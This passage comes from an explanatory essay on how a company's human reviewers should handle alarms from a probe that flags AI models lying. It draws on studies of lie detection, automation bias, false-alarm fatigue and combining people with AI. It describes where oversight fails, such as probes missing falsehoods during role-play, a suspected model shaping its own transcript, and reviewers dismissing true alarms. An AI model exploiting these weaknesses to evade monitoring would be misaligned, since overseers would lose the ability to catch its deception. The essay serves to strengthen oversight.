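These odds fall below 1 to 200 when g is above about 7.4%. If honest role-play sets off the detector in 20% of cases, the reviewer can reasonably dismiss an alarm that no other evidence supports. If the figure is 1%, the same as for the company's transcripts in general, the role-play instruction is no reason to dismiss the alarm. Deception might also be more common in role-play, for instance because some users use fiction to get a model to misbehave. If it were twice as common, g would have to be above about 15% for the odds to fall below 1 to 200.

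The reviewer should also check who wrote the instruction and whether the falsehood stayed inside the story. An instruction from the user or the company counts, but one the agent wrote for itself or found on a web page doesn't. If an agent playing a pirate falsely tells the user it has backed up their files, the role doesn't excuse the falsehood.

When a model is role-playing, the lack of a warning from a probe can also be less reassuring. Ghosh found in experiments that probe readings shift with the beliefs of the character a model is playing, so a probe might miss a falsehood that the character would believe.

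Other facts can justify a dismissal if the reviewer can confirm them. The company's records may show that it arranged a security test in which the agent was supposed to mislead someone. The flagged passage may be a quotation from a document the user asked the agent to summarise. Best of all, a server log may confirm the claim that set off the alarm.

Some facts discredit the score without showing that the model was honest. The company may have fitted the probe to an earlier version of the model, or a software fault may have cut off half the transcript. The reviewer should then ignore the score and judge the case on the base rate and the remaining evidence.

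A sincere-sounding explanation from the model does not justify overriding the rule, because a competent liar would offer one too. The model under suspicion writes much of the transcript, whereas the professor in Meehl's broken-leg example did not write the doctor's report. The strongest grounds for an override therefore come from records that the model could not have altered.

Reviewers also need to find out whether their overrides were right. Like the bail court, which learned only about defendants whom judges released, the company learns the truth mainly about alarms that reviewers escalate. It therefore discovers needless investigations but not the more harmful error of dismissing a real deception. To learn about dismissals, it has to investigate a random sample of them. If missing a deception is 200 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, the company would need to check about 600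 dismissed alarms and find no deception before it could be 95% confident that dismissing such alarms was worthwhile. That is more than half of the alarms the detector raises in a month, so the company may have to pool dismissals from several reviewers, and the result would not show which of them has good judgment.

Checking dismissals by reason, such as "role-play" or "security test", would be easier than checking them by reviewer. A reason that keeps passing the check is common enough to add to the rule, for example as a higher threshold for role-play transcripts. Reviewers would then need discretion mainly for facts too rare for the company to have measured.

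## What happens when people are given a lie detector's verdict

The stronger of the invented company's two reviewers has a d′ of 1.5, far higher than most people achieve when judging whether someone is lying. Researchers have measured how well people detect lies in hundreds of experiments, and more recently have tested what happens when people can see a detector's verdict.

### How well people detect lies unaided

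*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. Judges got 54% of statements right, where guessing would usually give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. The average d′ was 0.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

Adding independent ratings from a reviewer with that d′ to the detector's scores would help the company catch only about one more deception every two months, even if it weighted the two optimally. If it weighted them equally, it would catch 23 deceptions a month instead of 37.

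Experience doesn't seem to help much. In 20 comparisons using the same statements, police officers, judges, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people. The medium matters more, as people did worse with silent video than when they could hear or read the words. Reviewers who work from transcripts therefore don't seem to be at a particular disadvantage.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, consider whether such poor results arise because people look for the wrong signs or because there are few valid signs to find. Training could fix only the first problem.

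People also tend to believe what they hear, which is called truth bias. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 56% of statements true. According to Levine's truth-default theory (2014), listeners assume honesty because most people are honest most of the time, and they become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the bias is stronger in daily life, where nobody asks people to consider whether each statement is a lie.

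### Letting people overrule the detector

A detector's verdict that someone is lying could overcome this default. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested this with 1,640 written statements about people's plans for the coming week. Truthful writers described their own most important activity, while the others claimed somebody else's activity as theirs. Kleinberg and Verschuere trained a classifier on how often words from 93 categories appeared in 80% of the statements, then tested it on the rest.

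Next, 586 people rated the test statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive) and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group had no help. A second group started with the slider set to the classifier's estimate and could move it anywhere. A third group also started from the classifier's estimate but could move the slider by at most 10 points.

| | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged | AUROC |
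|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 40% | 0.75 |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% | 0.52 |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 24% | 0.49 |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 26% | 0.74 |

People who could freely overrule the classifier did no better than people who had never seen its estimates. Both groups agreed with it in only 47% of cases. Even on the 180 statements with uncertain estimates, between 40 and 60, the classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who could overrule it.

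If the company's reviewers treated its 1,036 monthly alarms as this group treated the statements, they would uphold about 9 of the 37 true alarms and 240 of the 999 false ones. The share of upheld alarms that are true would be 3.7%, barely above the 3.6% among all the alarms, so the company could do as well by discarding three quarters of its alarms at random.

The 10-point limit prevented most of the damage but produced no real gain. People caught fewer lies than the classifier and mistook fewer true statements for lies, while the AUROC stayed about the same. A stricter threshold for calling a statement a lie would have had much the same effect without anyone reading the statements.

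Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that people would notice implausible details that a word count misses, such as a visitor planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But each statement described a different stranger's plans, so the judges may seldom have known enough to spot such mistakes. The instructions also left out the classifier's accuracy, so the judges had little reason to defer to it.

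### Discounting confident accusations

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, did tell people how accurate the detector was. They showed 373 participants ten written statements each, half of them deceptive, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious detector. The researchers set the verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for the others.

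Verdicts ranged from −50 (a confident accusation of lying) to +50 (a confident verdict of truthfulness), and participants answered on the same scale. Participants moved further from the accurate detector's verdicts when it was confident, especially when it made an accusation, although the researchers had expected the opposite. When the accurate detector accused someone of lying, participants' ratings were on average 17 points higher than its verdict. When it called a statement truthful, their ratings were only about 3 points lower. Accusations averaged about −25 by design, so participants' ratings in those cases averaged about −8, just on the lying side of the scale.

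The accurate detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own, but the participants who used it reached 0.76. If the ratings of lies and truths followed bell curves of equal width, that drop would reduce the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from 30% to 9%. Participants with the weak detector reached 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the detector alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and 0.57 is about what people usually achieve without a detector.

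Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they could outperform the detector did tend to depart from its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.34). The researchers also suggest that people dislike calling someone a liar, and that an accusation without an explanation, however confident, isn't enough to overcome their assumption that others are honest.

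The finding about confidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 0 would be 5 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 and 45 points from a confident one of −45. Some of the apparent distrust of confident verdicts may therefore result from how the researchers measured it. The combined effect of accuracy, confidence and type of verdict also disappeared when they added back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

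The fall in AUROC doesn't have this problem, although some of it may come from differences in how people use a scale. The damage might be greater with a real detector. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than hesitant ones. A working probe's extreme scores should be stronger evidence than its borderline ones, so discounting them would do more harm.

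The participants were members of the public who received no bonus for accuracy and had only the text to judge from. They also weren't told of any consequences for the writers they accused. People with more at stake might use a detector differently.

### Experiments in which the verdict helped

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave both sides something to lose. Writers described their weekend plans, truthfully or falsely, and lost a bonus if a judge accused them of lying. Each of the 2,040 judges read one statement and earned a bonus for a correct verdict. They knew that half of the statements were lies. The researchers also trained a classifier that was right 67% of the time, and told the judges who might see its verdict that it did better than people on average.

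Without the classifier, judges accused only 19% of writers of lying, and their overall accuracy was 46%. In a group where every judge saw the classifier's verdict, accuracy was 56%. The reported rates imply that the share of lies caught rose from 16% to 37%, while the share of truthful writers falsely accused rose only from 23% to 24%. Judges who saw the verdict were still reluctant to accuse writers, agreeing with 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts.

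Another group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% did. When the verdict was an accusation, these buyers followed it 85% of the time. They may have been unusually ready to accuse people anyway, so the researchers let a further group request the verdict, then told them it was unavailable. Those who had requested it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The buyers accused 58% of writers. Wanting the verdict can't account for most of those accusations, so seeing it must have made the buyers accuse more people.

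But the experiment doesn't show that giving people a choice makes them use a detector better. The buyers may simply have been the people most willing to trust it. The researchers calculate that the no-choice group's results are about what you would expect if the 70% who wouldn't have asked for the verdict ignored it completely. Because so few people bought the verdict, overall accuracy in the group with a choice was only 51%.

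The order of the evidence can matter too. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. Nearly all say they will split, but 46% steal. An algorithm predicted their choices with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for people. It used the contestants' faces, voices, words, age and gender, and the size of the prize.

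In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips each. For some participants, the researchers flagged four clips as very likely to end in a steal or a split, and three of the four flags were correct. Showing the flags before the clips raised the AUROC on the flagged clips from 0.54 to 0.66. Showing them afterwards raised it only to 0.58, which was not a significant improvement. Of those who saw the flags first, 71% said they relied on the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards.

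Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias. People who see the flag first look for evidence that supports it, while people who have already formed an opinion defend it. If so, early flags work by making people agree with the algorithm, not by helping them examine the clip. This improves accuracy when the algorithm is better than the viewer, but it would also make a wrong flag more persuasive. For the company, the reviewer's rating would depend more on the detector's score.

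*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested how well people could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with varying amounts of help from a classifier that was 87% accurate. People alone were right 51% of the time. Highlighting the words that most influenced the classifier, without revealing its verdict, helped only slightly. Showing the verdict raised accuracy to 62%. Showing the verdict with the highlighted words raised it to 72.5%, and showing the verdict with the classifier's accuracy raised it to 75%.

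Much of the gain from explanations seems to have come from greater trust in a classifier that happened to be accurate, rather than from better judgment about when it was right. Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier more. Telling them it was only 50% accurate had the same effect, unless the researchers added that this meant "5 out of 10 times". People followed correct verdicts more often than wrong ones in all five versions that Lai and Tan compared, but the difference was significant in only two.

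### Why some studies report harm and others gains

Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers compare people who have a detector with people who don't, or with the detector alone.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the verdict | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 50% | 51% | 69% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, limited to 10 points | 50% | 67% | 69% |
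| von Schenk and colleagues, verdict shown to all | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, verdict for sale | 46% | 51% | 67% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, flag before the clip | 52% | 64% | 75% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, flag after the clip | 52% | 55% | 75% |
| Lai and Tan, verdict only | 51% | 62% | 87% |
| Lai and Tan, verdict and stated accuracy | 51% | 75% | 87% |

The figures for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cover only the clips they flagged or could have flagged. The study by Loconte and colleagues is missing because it had no group without a detector. Its participants did much worse than the accurate detector, but probably better than they would have done alone.

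In every row, people shown the verdict did at least slightly better than people alone but worse than the detector. A company that relies on unaided readers could therefore gain from showing them a verdict. People who overturned a verdict in these experiments were wrong more often than right, so a company that already acts on the detector's verdicts could lose by letting similar readers overturn them.

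Where people were free to disagree with the detector, they captured anywhere from almost none to about two thirds of its advantage. Kleinberg and Verschuere's 10-point limit preserved about nine tenths of it, but only because people could seldom reverse the classifier's verdict. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges without this limit gained nothing because, on their reading, those judges saw the estimate only after the statement. That may be right, but those judges also didn't know how accurate the classifier was, and Lai and Tan found that this information matters. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which explanation accounts for more. Stating the accuracy isn't enough by itself, since people in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues lost much of the detector's advantage even though they knew it was 89% accurate.

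### From human liars to AI models

All of these experiments tested people's judgments of other people. None used transcripts from AI models or scores from internal-state detectors, so applying the results to overseers is an inference.

The biggest difference between these experiments and oversight is that participants had no way to verify a stranger's account, whereas a reviewer can often compare an agent's report with its tool output. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Loconte and colleagues, found that combining people with AI tends to help on tasks where people are already better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better. A reviewer with a server log may well be better than the probe, so the experiments are a poor guide to such cases.

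They are a better guide when there is nothing to check, as when a model denies having a hidden goal. Suppose a reviewer is then as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's average judge, and the reviewer's judgment is independent of the detector. After an alarm, the chance of deception is 3.6%. It rises to 4.3% if the reviewer thinks the model is lying and falls to 3.1% if the reviewer believes the model. At a cost ratio of 200, the company should dismiss an alarm only if the chance is below about 0.5%, so this reviewer's opinion should almost never determine whether it does.

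Reviewers may discount accusations against an AI model even if they find it easier to accuse than a person. Loconte's participants discounted accusations although the experiment set no penalty for the writers, which suggests that the bias may persist without social consequences. Accusing a model might be easier because it doesn't lose a bonus or a reputation, and the reviewer doesn't have to face it afterwards. But it may still have social consequences within the company, because an investigation can hold up colleagues' work.

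Bond and DePaulo found that people talking with someone were more inclined to believe that person than onlookers were. If that carries over to AI models, a reviewer who questions the model directly may trust it more without being any better at telling whether it lied.

Training might help, but practice alone probably won't. After each guess, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some participants what the contestant had chosen, and those participants' accuracy didn't improve over 20 clips. Structured methods, such as scoring a statement against set criteria or questioning the speaker strategically, have done better, with accuracy of about 70% according to Loconte and colleagues. Those methods rely on how human liars talk, so they may not work on a language model. Familiarity with the speaker also helped in Bond and DePaulo's data, raising accuracy from 52% to 56%. A reviewer who reads one model's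 transcripts every day might have a similar advantage until the company replaces the model.

Truth bias looks more reasonable when deception is rare than it did in the laboratory. When half of the statements are lies, a judge who accuses only a fifth of the writers must miss most of the lies. In the company's traffic, where 999 transcripts in 1,000 are honest, assuming honesty is nearly always correct, and it is still correct for 96% of flagged transcripts. Reviewers who learn this from experience may become even readier to dismiss alarms than the participants were. But the experiments scored a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad, while the company regards a miss as 200 times worse, so truth bias pushes its reviewers towards the mistake it considers far worse.

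## Automation bias, neglect of the detector and fatigue from false alarms

In the lie-detection experiments, people mostly trusted the detector too little, but studies of cockpit warnings and other automated aids have often found that people trust them too much. The invented company should prepare for both mistakes, because the same reviewer can make both.

### Four different failures

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". With a detector, these can take four forms:

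- A commission error is following a wrong alarm without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Investigating a false alarm is not a commission error, because the investigation is how the reviewer learns that the alarm was false. Shutting down an agent whose server log clears it would be one.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no warning.
- Automation neglect is giving a good aid less weight than its accuracy deserves.
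- The cry-wolf effect is responding slowly or not at all after many false alarms.

Researchers usually group commission and omission errors as automation bias. Neglect and the cry-wolf effect can look alike because either may leave a true alarm unanswered. But the cry-wolf effect comes from experience with a detector's alarms, while a reviewer can neglect a detector from the first day. A stricter threshold might therefore cure the cry-wolf effect without reducing neglect.

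### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. This distinction links these failures to the threshold. A reviewer can do one without the other, for example by investigating every alarm while still reading unflagged transcripts carefully.

How much compliance and reliance the company's detector deserves depends on the threshold:

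| False-alarm rate | Alarms a month | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of deception without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 114 | 12% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | 1,036 | 3.6% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5% | 5,059 | 1.3% | 1 in 2,600 |

A strict threshold makes alarms rarer and more credible, so reviewers are more likely to follow a wrong one. It also leaves more deceptions unflagged (86 of the 100 at the 0.1% rate), and a reviewer who relaxes whenever there is no alarm will miss them. A lenient threshold makes the absence of an alarm more trustworthy, but the extra false alarms encourage the cry-wolf effect. Neglect of the detector depends less on the threshold, although frequent false alarms will seem to confirm a sceptical reviewer's doubts.

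Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while an aid watched for system failures. An aid that often missed failures seemed to reduce only their reliance. An aid that often gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt their overall performance more.

### Errors that would not happen without the aid

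In *Automation*, Skitka describes the founding experiment on automation bias, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

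Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map in front of them showed the mistake. Even so, they responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with 84 for students without the aid. An aid can thus improve overall accuracy while causing errors that people would rarely make alone. This is worthwhile only if the new errors are no more serious than the ones the aid prevents.

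On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. But those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. A reviewer is therefore more at risk when handling a thousand alarms alongside other duties than when judging a single transcript.

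Better aids can make people try less hard. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI help of varying quality in assessing job applications. Those with the more accurate AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the less accurate AI. If reviewers react the same way, an improved detector could lead to fewer correct decisions, at least where reviewers have evidence the detector lacks.

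A reviewer may follow a wrong alarm because they never checked the other evidence, checked it but discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. A log of the files they opened would show only whether they checked.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, people worked on a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of them responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true.

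At the company's 1% threshold, reviewers who behaved like this would investigate only 3.6% of the alarms. If they chose alarms at random, they would find 1.3 of the 37 deceptions flagged each month. They would find 1.7 of the 14 flagged at the 0.1% threshold, but only 0.8 of the 64 flagged at the 5% threshold. Setting the threshold to flag more deceptions would therefore reduce the number they found.

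This calculation is crude, because the alarms in the experiment were true far more often than the company's, and sensible reviewers would start with the highest scores. But it shows that the theoretically best threshold is best only if reviewers investigate every alarm. A company whose reviewers have begun to skip alarms may catch more deceptions by raising the threshold.

False alarms don't always make people stop responding to true ones. In 2009, Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined alerts that warn American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers probably kept responding to true alerts because they can see the aircraft on their own screens and judge an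 alert quickly. The company's reviewers, however, may have to read a long transcript to judge an alarm, and 96% of their alarms are false.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers may miss rare deceptions even if they read every flagged transcript. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

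The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of a screening centre over several months, so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When they read the same mammograms in a single test, where cancer was common, they missed 12%.

Further experiments suggest that when targets are rare, searchers mostly become less willing to report one, without getting much worse at telling targets from other items. Like truth bias, this pushes the company's reviewers towards the more serious mistake.

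The effect may be larger or smaller for reading transcripts than for searching images. But if the mammography figures applied, reviewers would recognise about 26 of the 37 flagged deceptions, while a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts would lead the company to expect 33. The company should therefore measure its reviewers' hit rate with deceptions as rare as in the real queue.

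### What a verdict does to later judgment

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of a wrong verdict affects people's judgments. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read witness statements about three crimes and judged whether each defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, which they could confirm or change. In the third case, this assessment contradicted the witnesses.

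Among participants who judged that case before seeing the wrong assessment, 66% agreed with the witnesses, compared with only 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But the benefit of judging first mostly disappeared once the first group saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them then gave the answer that the witnesses supported, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first.

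Only 17% of participants across both groups gave the same wrong answer as the AI, and 39% gave the right one, so about 45% must have answered "medium". A wrong verdict seems mainly to have made people doubt evidence they could read correctly on their own. In an alarm queue, such doubt might lead overseers to order a needless second review after a false alarm, or to report a real deception less firmly when the detector had not flagged it.

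The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had similar results when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment early had made people more accurate in the first experiment, but the second found no significant difference.

Officials in Catalonia seem far more compliant than these participants. According to Agudo and colleagues, they disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, just 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend, and the tool doesn't show officials that figure. The low rate of disagreement gives little sign that officials catch the tool's mistakes, though it doesn't prove automation bias, since they may agree with most ratings for good reasons.

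The direction of the error also matters. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers the grade came from an AI system and told others it came from a colleague.

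When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they believed an AI had proposed it. When the proposed grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. The teachers appear to have taken harshness as a sign that the AI was rigorous, although in general they rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague.

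This result may be compatible with the lie-detection experiments, in which people discounted accusations. The teachers' study compared an AI with a colleague who made the same mistake, so it doesn't show that teachers gave the AI more weight than it deserved overall. Calling someone a liar may also be harder than leaving a low grade in place. The more useful finding for the company is that stated distrust didn't make teachers more vigilant, so reviewers who say they don't trust the detector may still fail to correct it.

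Gathering more evidence can strengthen a reviewer's trust in a wrong verdict, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. On average, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

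The research helped participants to some extent, because they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But they were right only 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%, though that group is too small for a firm comparison.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. An agent's report that contains nine true statements and one lie could mislead a reviewer in this way. Each statement the reviewer confirms makes the report look more reliable, although none of them has any bearing on the lie.

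### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight experts give to an aid. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They counted a judgment as accurate if it agreed with a panel of five experienced specialists.

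The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' in the best way would have given 0.88. Radiologists who were shown the predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers compared radiologists' estimates for the same patients with and without the AI. They described the change with an equation:

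log odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without the AI

Here the log odds are those of disease, and the AI's evidence is the log of its likelihood ratio. An ideal reasoner would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. In that model, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

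If the company's reviewers gave the detector a weight of 0.26, an alarm that should multiply the odds of deception by 37 would multiply them by only 2.6 (37 to the power of 0.26). They would investigate only if their own reading favoured deception by about 2 to 1. An ideal reviewer would investigate unless their own reading favoured honesty by about 7 to 1. Even the company's stronger reviewer would investigate only about 23 of the 37 true alarms, instead of nearly all.

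Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate, because it can lead them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Underweighting the AI's evidence wouldn't have this effect, since someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth than someone who doesn't adjust at all.

Suppose 15% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. By itself, this should raise suspicion. But if the radiologist already thinks the X-ray looks very suspicious and expects the AI to give a higher figure, 30% is mildly reassuring. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

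The company's reviewers could make the same mistake with a harmless story about a swindler. The subject might make them suspicious, and they might then take a borderline score as confirmation.

### Why one reviewer can do both

The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's strong evidence and were misled by its weak evidence. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told *Radiology Today* that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings. The balance varied among radiologists, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it.

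People's reactions can also depend on how confident the aid appears, so someone can accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones without having a settled attitude of trust or distrust. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI system that stated its confidence in each recommendation. When the stated confidence didn't match the AI's real accuracy, participants tended to accept wrong recommendations made with high confidence and reject correct ones made with low confidence.

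A wish to save effort can also lead reviewers both to neglect a detector and to trust it too much. A busy reviewer may dismiss alarms because most are false (too little compliance) and skip unflagged transcripts because most are honest (too much reliance). The reviewer would then miss both flagged and unflagged deceptions.

Fear of blame can also influence reviewers. Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky who received an explicit recommendation from a risk-scoring system in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient made judges more lenient, beyond the effect of the risk prediction. Albright argues that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. Similarly, a reviewer who missed a deception can point out that the detector raised no alarm, but one who dismissed a true alarm has no such excuse. Reviewers who fear blame should therefore be more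 likely to follow alarms and less likely to look for deceptions the detector missed.

Reviewers seem most likely to over-rely on a detector when they have other work, when the detector has usually been right, and when they see a confident verdict before forming their own view. They are more likely to neglect it when they feel sure of their own reading or don't know how accurate it is. After a long run of false alarms, they may start to ignore alarms altogether, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A company that uses one detector for both routine traffic and a few serious investigations may therefore have to get reviewers to rely on it less in one setting and more in the other.

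### How well the usual remedies work

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that training reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students who were told about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, while students with ordinary training followed 64%. Telling students they must verify every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each one, or giving them a partner who also monitored the instruments made no significant difference to either kind of error.

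The difference between the two errors makes sense, because an alarm prompts a trained person to remember the advice, while nothing prompts them when the detector stays silent. The company could therefore expect training to reduce hasty action on alarms more than it helps reviewers find unflagged deceptions.

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) told some airline pilots that they would have to account for how they used the automation in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced both kinds of error by holding them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy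 of their decisions.

The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. Reviewers' written justifications may therefore describe evidence they never saw, even when they don't intend to mislead anyone. A company needs its own record of what reviewers checked, as well as their account.

Financial incentives have done little to help. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant effect from paying radiologists for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues offered some of their freelancers $15 for each correct answer, but those freelancers still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

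Explanations can increase trust without improving judgment. Randomly highlighted words had this effect in Lai and Tan's study. Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful, and the list didn't improve accuracy. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it.

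Showing people arguments for both possible answers was more promising. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned an AI system about four problems each. The half who first read the AI's arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The comparison that favoured the arguments was unplanned, so it needs to be repeated. The equivalent for the company would be to show reviewers the best argument that the AI was honest alongside the best argument that it was deceptive.

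Displaying the AI's confidence has the largest measured benefit, but only if that confidence is accurate. Fregosi and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence, meaning that the AI is right about as often as it claims, improved participants' accuracy by 20%, compared with 2% for poorly calibrated confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less often and take longer over their diagnoses. The extra time is useful only if the AI is likely to be wrong.

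People often fail to notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024), only 26% of the people with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The rate of misuse was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with a well-calibrated one.

A detector fitted to equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples will overstate the chance of deception unless the company corrects its figures for the real base rate. Without the correction, it would display an average alarm as a 97% chance of deception instead of 3.6%. A new reviewer who saw 97% might act on the alarm without checking it, while an experienced one who had seen 27 false alarms for every true one might stop reading them. Even after the correction, the company should check the displayed figures against confirmed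 cases as they accumulate.

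## Procedures for combining detector and reviewer

The usual way to combine a person with an AI system is to show the person the system's answer and let them decide. On average, this does worse than leaving the decision to whichever of the two is better at the task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

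In one study from the analysis, people used an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by always copying it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

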